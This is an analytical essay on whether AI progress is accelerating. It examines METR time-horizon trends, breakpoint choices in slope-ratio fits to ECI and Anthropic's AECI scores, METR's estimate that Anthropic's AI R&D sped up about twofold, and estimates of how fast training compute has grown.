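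Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The spline also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's formula did, which is a good reason to take the bend seriously. The cause of the bend is less clear. Human times for 29% of the tasks are expert estimates, and METR drew its shorter and longer tasks from different collections, so the flat stretch could be a feature of this task set rather than of AI.

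Frontier models crossed much of the flat stretch in 2024, when the trend sped up. The table divides the growth since then into the periods before and after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using METR's larger task set.

| Period | Time horizon | Growth | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About 5.5 to 60 minutes | 11x | 83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 5.3x | 113 |

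Most of the first period falls within the flat stretch, and all of the second comes after it. Growth was slower in the second period, consistent with the spline, but still nearly twice as fast as the 207-day trend. The flat stretch may therefore explain some of the 89-day figure, but not the whole speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

### A curve that levels off

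Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, do dispute it. They took the horizons of 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve against release date:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Such a curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off at γ. Their best fit puts the inflection point at June 6, 2025, so growth had already begun to slow. METR had fitted the same kind of curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

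The fits differ partly because they measure errors in different units. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimize squared errors in the horizon itself. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, then adds about 1,200 to the total squared error, while giving GPT-2 a horizon 100 times too long adds only 11. Their S-shaped curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Its average squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR did not fit its line to minimize that quantity, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable.

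Time horizons also did not level off where their simple curve predicts. An S-shaped curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. Near that point, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July on the same tasks, so the curve should level off at roughly 200 minutes. METR put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on those tasks, although with a very wide interval. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours on the larger set, and the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above 200 minutes.

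In a more durable argument, Ge and colleagues treat capability as the product of separate technologies, such as the base model and reasoning, each of which follows its own S-shaped curve. If k technologies start out growing at the same rate, the log growth rate of the product is k times that rate, and it falls by one share as each technology levels off, until growth stops. A series of breakthroughs can therefore sustain a long exponential trend, which ends when the breakthroughs stop. Their fit put the inflection point for reasoning at June 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time reported that November shows no sign of a slowdown, which could mean that their date was wrong or that a new technology is sustaining growth.

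Past horizons alone can't show which curve is right. METR notes that the left side of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis on LessWrong, fitted four plausible trends to the data on the larger task set. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different.

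Growth could also become faster than exponential. According to the METR note by one of the paper's main authors, an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must eventually come faster. Forecasts depend heavily on how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. In one well-known model of AI timelines, changing only that number moves the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

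### How much the other assumptions matter

The statistical method affects a single model's horizon more than it affects the trend. METR tested this in March 2026, mostly on Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured, with a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes.

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 or similar models |
|---|---|
| Different S-shaped curves or smoothing methods | Up to 35% shorter |
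| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Counting no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% shorter |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 25–40% shorter, with great uncertainty |

The shape of the standard curve explains part of the first row. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and the curve can fit those failures only by falling more gradually, which raises the task length at which it reaches 50%. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

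Because these changes mainly shorten the horizons of the newest models, they lengthen the doubling time, but not by much over a long window. The horizon grew from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 12 hours in 1,059 days, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 138 days. Cutting the 12 hours by 35% raises the doubling time to 150 days.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (November 29, 2026), found the same pattern. METR treats each task's human time as exact. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the final results widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every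 variation.

The result makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length does change the slope, and METR's human data is weakest for its long tasks. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the larger set. If METR's estimates made the longest tasks look twice as long as they are, Opus 4.5's horizon could be double its true value. Correcting this would lengthen the doubling time by 8% measured from GPT-2, but by 21% measured from GPT-4o. Such an error would therefore affect the long-run trend much less than the claim that the trend has recently sped up.

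ErnestScribbler could not test for an error in the opposite direction. If METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured. Settling this requires data on who attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for them.

### The newest models are the hardest to measure

The most recent point on the chart most affects whether progress seems to be speeding up, and it is also the least certain. According to METR (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and none of the 228 tasks in the larger set takes more than 30 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the data don't show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

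The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With GPT-4's horizon held at 3.5 minutes, the low end gives a doubling time of 163 days and the high end gives 104 days. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, along with its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its full title that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is expensive, so the estimates depend even more on guesses about how long the work takes humans.

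The 3.6-month doubling time describes progress on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that runs. It leaves out open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train models on millions of automatic checks of code, but a program can't easily check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

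## Has AI progress accelerated, and does the answer depend on where the trend is split?

METR's doubling times shrink when the window starts later, which suggests that AI progress has sped up. To measure the speed-up, an analyst has to choose a date at which to split the trend, then compare the rates before and after it. Analysts have split the trend in April 2024, September 2024, October 2025 and February 2026, and their estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1x to more than 4x.

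### How a two-piece fit works

A two-piece linear fit describes a series with two straight lines that meet at a date called the breakpoint. If y is the score, t the date and t* the breakpoint, the formula is

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t*)

The last term is zero before the breakpoint, so the line rises by b per year until then and by b + c per year afterward. The slope ratio is (b + c) / b, so a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. The method suits the ECI, whose differences are meaningful, and the logarithm of the time horizon.

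This formula only allows the trend to change slope. A trend can also jump to a higher level and continue at its old pace, or jump and become steeper. If an analyst fits this formula to a series that only jumped, the jump appears as a steeper slope.

The slope ratio is least reliable when the breakpoint is recent. Suppose scores truly rise by 15 points a year, a new model arrives every two months, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The table gives the error in a line fitted only to the models after the breakpoint, assuming the analyst knows the earlier slope exactly.

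| Models in the final segment | Time they span | Standard error of the slope, points a year | Slope ratio, one standard error either side of the true value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 17.0 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 3 | 4 months | 8.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 4 | 6 months | 5.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 6 | 10 months | 2.9 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 12 | 22 months | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data turns this noise into a bias. The most tempting breakpoint is just before an unusually large jump. Splitting there puts the jump in the later segment and the slower period before it in the earlier one, which raises the later slope and often lowers the earlier one.

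Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's public ECI show how much the ratio can change with the choice of breakpoint. In the table, one straight line runs from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to the model at the breakpoint, and another runs from that model to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 1.7 |
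| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 13.5 | 23.2 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14.7 | 22.1 | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 13.8 | 44.3 | 3.2 |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 13.9 | 144.6 | 10.4 |

The last row covers only twelve days, too short a period for its ratio to be credible. The 3.2 in the row above is more credible, but its final segment is only 54 days long. The four earlier breakpoints give fairly similar ratios, which is better evidence of a real change than a high ratio at any one of them.

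### The break in 2024

When Epoch AI split the ECI frontier by date, the break fell in April 2024, and growth rose 90%, from about 8 points a year to 15. METR's time horizon accelerated less, by 40%, in October 2024. When Epoch AI instead split the ECI frontier by type of model, the rate was 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3.

The April 2024 breakpoint, like the start of the fast time-horizon trend, falls months before OpenAI's first reasoning model. This may be because the fitted formula allows a bend but not a jump. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts about five points above its line for other models in September 2024 and rises eight points a year faster. Extended backward, the lines cross about seven months earlier, around February 2024. The formula has to place the bend near that crossing, months before the jump that caused it.

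The size of the 2024 acceleration also depends on where the earlier segment starts. In the scores that Epoch AI used for the split by date, GPT-3.5 (March 2022) has 118.6, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 125.8 and GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) has 127.3. The frontier rose by about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, but by only 1.4 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, because the second period starts after GPT-4's large jump. The later rate of 15 points a year would then be roughly 4 or 11 times the earlier rate, instead of 90% faster. These early scores are very uncertain (GPT-4's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7), so a line through many models is a better guide than any pair. Progress is faster after the break in every version, though, so the evidence that progress accelerated in 2024 is much stronger than the evidence for how much it accelerated.

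### Testing curves on models they have not seen

A breakpoint that only fits noise should forecast badly. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore tested how well eight curves forecast four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning programming test.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | One constant pace |
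| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint that software selects |
| Log-augmented linear | A pace that rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | A pace that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
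| Hyperbolic | A score that reaches infinity on a finite date |

The software behind the piecewise curve adds a second line only if the fit improves enough to justify the extra parameters.

To test how well each curve forecasts, Epoch AI fitted it to the ECI scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curve and measured the error again, repeating this until no models were left. Epoch AI calculated the error for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, but chose the six-month error in advance as its main measure. To check whether the leading curve had won by luck, it dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily series, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original leader in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

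On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress since 2023 has clearly been too fast to fit a single straight line. The reasoning split, in which reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models, gave the best forecasts overall. Several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. That is a serious problem for forecasting, because one of those curves reaches infinity.

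WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change in the trend reliably. WeirdML may therefore be an exception because the acceleration is limited to certain kinds of tasks, or because there was too little data to detect it.

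The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to work that a program can't check. The same caveat applies to METR's latest time horizons.

Testing on later models guards against overfitting a curve, but it can't fully guard against hindsight in choosing which curves to test. By April 2026 everyone knew that reasoning models had done well, so a curve that fitted them separately started with an advantage. Epoch AI concedes that reasoning models are not a clean category. The split dates the change well but doesn't isolate its cause, because within the same few months companies also began to use more computing power when running models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

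### Claude Mythos Preview and the short final segment

The next dispute began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the ECI. AECI includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's models had followed a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview scored well above it. Anthropic published slope ratios for more than one breakpoint.

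| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the breakpoint by ten weeks more than doubled the ratio, although both fits end at the same model. If a model sits d points above an old line of slope b, and the breakpoint came T years earlier, a new line drawn from the old one up to that model has a slope ratio of

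1 + d / (b × T)

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, which makes the model about five months ahead of the trend. With a breakpoint at Opus 4.6, two months earlier, the formula gives a ratio of 3.6. A breakpoint at Opus 4.5 gives 2.2, and one a full year earlier gives 1.4. These ratios differ somewhat from Anthropic's because a fitted line doesn't pass exactly through each model's score. The ratio falls as the breakpoint moves earlier only because the formula spreads the same five-month lead over a longer period.

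Claude Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about one point above the earlier trend line, which is within the error. Anthropic's slope ratio didn't change because it uses only models that set a record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. A frontier series always includes an unexpectedly high score but excludes any return to trend that follows.

Still, Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was a fluke. Mythos was a new family of models above Opus, so a smaller model could fall short of it without the frontier having slowed. Opus 4.7 also came nine days later, too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much in building it. Opus 4.7 does count against the idea that progress had sped up across all of Anthropic's models by April. Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's jump to human research and not to help from AI, but gave no details.

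### METR's estimate for Anthropic

By autumn there were more models to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks' work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

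METR set the breakpoint at October 2025 and compared progress since then with progress from March 2024 onward.

| Analysis of AECI scores | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also called it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

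The recent trend line on METR's chart rises about 29 points a year, almost exactly the 28.8 that Anthropic got in April with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. The rate of 67.4 points a year from the later breakpoint did not last. This somewhat supports the 1.9, because the models released since April could have contradicted the lower figure. The check is imperfect, since the two analyses use slightly different breakpoints and Anthropic may have revised the index in between.

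The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when all developers are included is the largest objection within METR's own numbers. Epoch AI's public scores show how such a drop can arise. In October 2025 the best model overall was GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3, while Anthropic's best was Sonnet 4.5, at 146.9. From then to Claude Fable 5, the industry frontier rose 18.2 points a year and Anthropic's rose 22.4, because Anthropic also had to close a gap of more than three points. Measured from Claude 3 Opus, the slope ratio is 1.2 for the industry and 1.7 for Anthropic.

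METR offers two explanations for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have understated its models' ability, in which case part of the later rise is a correction. A small error would be enough to explain the gap. If the true level at the breakpoint was four points higher than measured, the earlier slope would be about 18 points a year instead of 15, the later one 25 instead of 29, and the ratio would drop from 1.9 to 1.4. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' earlier scores would then overstate their models' ability, and the industry-wide ratio of 1.4 would be too low. The benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

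METR had other evidence, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of what METR considered most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals. Anthropic said they were meant to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The public case for 1.9 therefore rests mainly on AECI, and outsiders can't check some of the data behind METR's confidence.

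### One jump or a steeper slope?

A simpler account of 2026 is that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are consistent with this account. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.

METR's chart also includes models that Anthropic has not released, and a one-time jump alone cannot explain their scores. After a single jump, later models should rise along a line parallel to the old one, which six months after Mythos Preview would be about 7.5 points higher than in April. A line rising 29 points a year would be 14.5 points higher. The unreleased models follow the steeper line, and the seven-point gap between the two lines is more than twice the usual error in a recent ECI score. According to Mowshowitz,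 adding these models raised the slope ratio from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's recent reports, to 1.9.

A jump combined with a change in slope is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope | Slope 1.63x the earlier one |
| The same jump, with the slope changing ten weeks later | Slope 1.69x the earlier one |
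| Opus models only, without Mythos | Recent slope of 34.8 points a year |

The ten-week delay reflects the time researchers would need to learn to use a better model and train its successor. Allowing a jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.65x. dprkay finds it hard not to assume a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

Opus appears to have accelerated even more, but its trend can't continue, because at 34.8 points a year it would soon overtake the Mythos trend, which rises 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up because Anthropic trains it on the output of the larger Mythos models. If so, some of the Opus acceleration is a delayed effect of the Mythos jump.

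The chart also has fewer independent points than it seems to. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If dprkay is right, the two unreleased models add little information about the slope. dprkay concludes that the pace is now about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026.

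### Did each company speed up once?

Epoch AI's 2024 break is in the industry frontier, while METR's 2025 break is in Anthropic's models. If both applied to the whole industry, progress would now be nearly four times as fast as in 2023, and no measure shows that. nostalgebraist raises this objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. On this account, the frontier's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and because OpenAI led the field, its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic had no such break in 2024, but it sped up about twofold in late 2025, which carried it to the front. Each company would then have sped up once, at different times, perhaps in both cases because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

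Readers can check this with Epoch AI's public scores. Each rate in the table is the slope of a straight line between two of a company's record-setting models.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16.5 |
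| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 11.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22.4 |

The pattern matches the objection well. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and then hardly changed, while Anthropic's was fairly steady until late 2025 and then rose by about 70%.

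But this result also depends on the breakpoint. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5 had two months earlier. Splitting OpenAI's series at GPT-5 Pro instead of GPT-5 gives 12.8 points a year before the split and 21.1 after, a ratio of 1.65. OpenAI would then have sped up a second time, in the same autumn as Anthropic, which would suggest a shared cause, such as AI coding tools that had just become useful. The GPT-5 split seems fairer because GPT-5 Pro is a low starting point, but moving the split by just two months changes whether the two companies appear to have sped up together. A few more OpenAI releases would do more to settle this than refitting the existing ones.

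### Whether progress sped up, and why

A slope ratio measures how much the pace changed, but not why. The evidence that Anthropic's measured progress has sped up is fairly strong, even if the factor is nearer 1.5 than 2, but the evidence about the cause is much weaker. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If the 80% refers to the extra pace in a 2x speedup, AI alone would have taken Anthropic from 1x to about 1.8x, and other factors would have added the remaining 0.2x.

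*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. That leaves better methods, which could come from AI assistance, from more or better researchers, or from ideas that happened to pay off. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favored a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

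Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each supply half of that growth, and training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold speedup would require labor to become four to nine times as productive.

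Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to roughly 10x. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. The match is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the claim in question.

OpenAI's figures are evidence against a large boost from AI, according to Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a large boost at one company should show up at the other. OpenAI reported in November that its researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July and that lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Under Cotra's formula, an eightfold increase in labor would speed up algorithmic progress by about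 2.8x, but Grendel1209 doubts that lines of code measure labor. The flat number of experiments may mean that AI is producing code without producing research. It may also mean that computing power limits how many experiments anyone can run, in which case any gain would have to come from choosing better experiments, which a count doesn't measure.

A speed-up can also come from catching up on delayed progress, whether or not AI helped. On November 24, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss trend has a kink around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information largely explains the kink. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power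 to spare. gw doesn't claim certainty, but considers this the explanation that others must improve on and faults METR for leaving it out.

matheus popst makes a related argument about the ECI as a whole. The index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers, so those tools can't have caused the first acceleration. popst's alternative is that companies were scaling up expensive new methods from very low starting levels. Suppose that a company spends 1 unit of computing power on reinforcement learning and 99 on everything else. Multiplying the 1 by ten adds 9 units to the bill. Multiplying it by ten again adds 90, which nearly doubles the total. The first few steps are cheap and fast, and then the method can grow only as fast as the company's whole budget. dprkay thinks that reinforcement learning already takes so large a share of training compute that it may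 be impossible to double again.

The explanations predict different trends for 2027. If companies have been scaling reinforcement learning from a low base, the slope should fall as the room for further scaling runs out. If the cause is a backlog of postponed work, progress should surge and then return to its earlier trend. If the main cause is AI assistance, the slope should keep rising, because each better model should help more than the last. So far, a straight line fits Anthropic's scores since October 2025 about as well as could be expected, but a gentle curve in either direction would be hard to detect with a year of data.

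## How fast is AI computing power growing?

Several explanations for the recent speed-up depend on computing power. Published estimates of its growth range from 2.5x to nearly 12x a year, even though it ought to be easier to measure than capability. The estimates differ partly because "AI computing power" can mean the compute used to train one model, the chips companies buy in a quarter, or all the chips they own. Most of the remaining difference comes from the time periods and samples used.

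### Training compute since 2012

The best-known estimate of growth in training compute comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). OpenAI estimated how many operations it took to train 15 AI systems published since 2012, fitted a line to the logarithms and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system of 2017. OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. It did not filter out unusually large or small systems.

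Where a paper lacked the detail to count operations, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed that the chips usually ran at a third of their top speed. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size have little effect on the estimated growth rate over five years. Even if the AlexNet figure were 2.5 times too low and the AlphaGo Zero figure 2.5 times too high, the doubling time between them would be 3.9 months.

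A few estimates involved larger judgments. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI multiplied the compute of the training run described in the paper by about 32, because the production version was trained on far more data. From AlexNet to that system, compute doubled every 3.5 months with the adjustment and every 5.4 months without it.

OpenAI also changed its baseline. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the original article described Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as a doubling every 18 months, which would have meant 12x growth since 2012. The current text uses a doubling every two years, which gives 7x. This change raised the ratio of AI's growth to Moore's Law growth from 25,000 to 43,000, although the AI data had hardly changed.

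Four years later, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system had to advance the state of the art and meet one criterion of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations, though the researchers used their own judgment for recent systems. They dropped five systems that used far less compute than others of their time and kept all those that used far more. From 2010 onward, compute doubled every 5.6 months, or grew 4.4x a year. Starting in 2012 instead changed the doubling time by only 0.1 months.

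To find out why OpenAI's figure was so much faster, they repeated the calculation for OpenAI's period and for the years after it.

| Window | Systems | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate, 2012 to 2017 | 15 | 3.4 months | 12x |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 9.5x |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 6.3x |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.3x |

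A sample twice the size of OpenAI's gave almost the same answer for the same years, so the window explains most of the difference.

Growth over the full period is slower than in either half because the separate trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the later one begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹, about twenty times lower. Several unusually large systems appeared in late 2017 or shortly before, and most of those that followed were more typical in size. Reporting only the growth rates for the two halves would leave out this drop.

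### The same outliers can steepen a trend or flatten it

The largest of those systems were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two 2017 versions of DeepMind's Go program. OpenAI's data include only AlphaGo Zero, which falls near the end of the window, so its high value makes the trend line steeper. In a window from 2016 to 2022, both systems fall near the beginning, so their high values make the line flatter (a base effect).

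Sevilla and colleagues measured growth in AI computing power using only record-setters, the systems that had used more compute than any before them. The records since 2016 doubled every 8.5 months (2.7x a year) with the two AlphaGo systems included, and every 7.5 months (3.0x a year) without them. Removing those two raised the number of records from seven to nine, because four later systems that had used less compute than AlphaGo Zero now counted. The researchers caution against fitting trends to record-setters, since a few outliers are likely to dominate.

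Extrapolating from an outlier can produce large errors. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came about 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, GPT-3's training run would have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's. Alex Lyzhov estimated that it used 1.5 times as much, and Sevilla and colleagues, who cite Lyzhov's analysis, estimate that it used less.

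Sevilla and colleagues preferred to describe two trends. In their account, large companies with bigger budgets began a separate line of very large models around the end of 2015, trained with 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones. The computing power used to train the large models then doubled about every ten months, while that of ordinary models kept doubling every five to six. This account fits the data, but the researchers picked out the large models by eye and then chose a cutoff that reproduced their choice. They were not confident in the distinction, and warned that the slower growth of the large models might be noise.

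The warning was sensible, since Epoch AI's later estimates put growth at 4x to 5x a year. The newest, from 2026, is about 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Sevilla and colleagues had found growth of 2.3x a year for large models, with an interval that reached only 2.9x. Restricting the sample to language models removes the Go programs and their base effect without a rule about outliers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) restates growth for frontier models from 2010 to 2024 as a doubling every five to six months, or 4.0x to 5.3x a year.

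The 5x estimate depends on companies revealing enough to estimate their training runs. The largest run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a model from July 2025. At 5x growth per year, a company would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026. If it published no details, a chart of known records would stay flat while actual compute kept growing.

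### Training runs have grown faster than the machines behind them

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5x a year since 2019, doubling every nine months. Both the number of chips in each supercomputer and the speed of each chip grew 1.6x a year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single data center has grown faster, at 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months.

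If training compute grows 5x a year but the computing power of the machines grows only 2.5x, companies have to find another factor of two each year. They can run the machines for longer, use more of their capacity or combine several sites, but these options run out eventually. If companies relied only on longer runs, a training run that took one week in 2020 would take 32 weeks in 2025. The 5x trend should therefore slow unless the machines' computing power starts to grow faster.

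### Chips sold and chips installed

A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips sold in a quarter. A stock is the total that has built up by a given date, such as all the chips in use. Sales add to the stock of computing power, so the stock keeps growing even if sales stop rising.

To add up the computing power of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* (2026) counts a Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s because it can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second.

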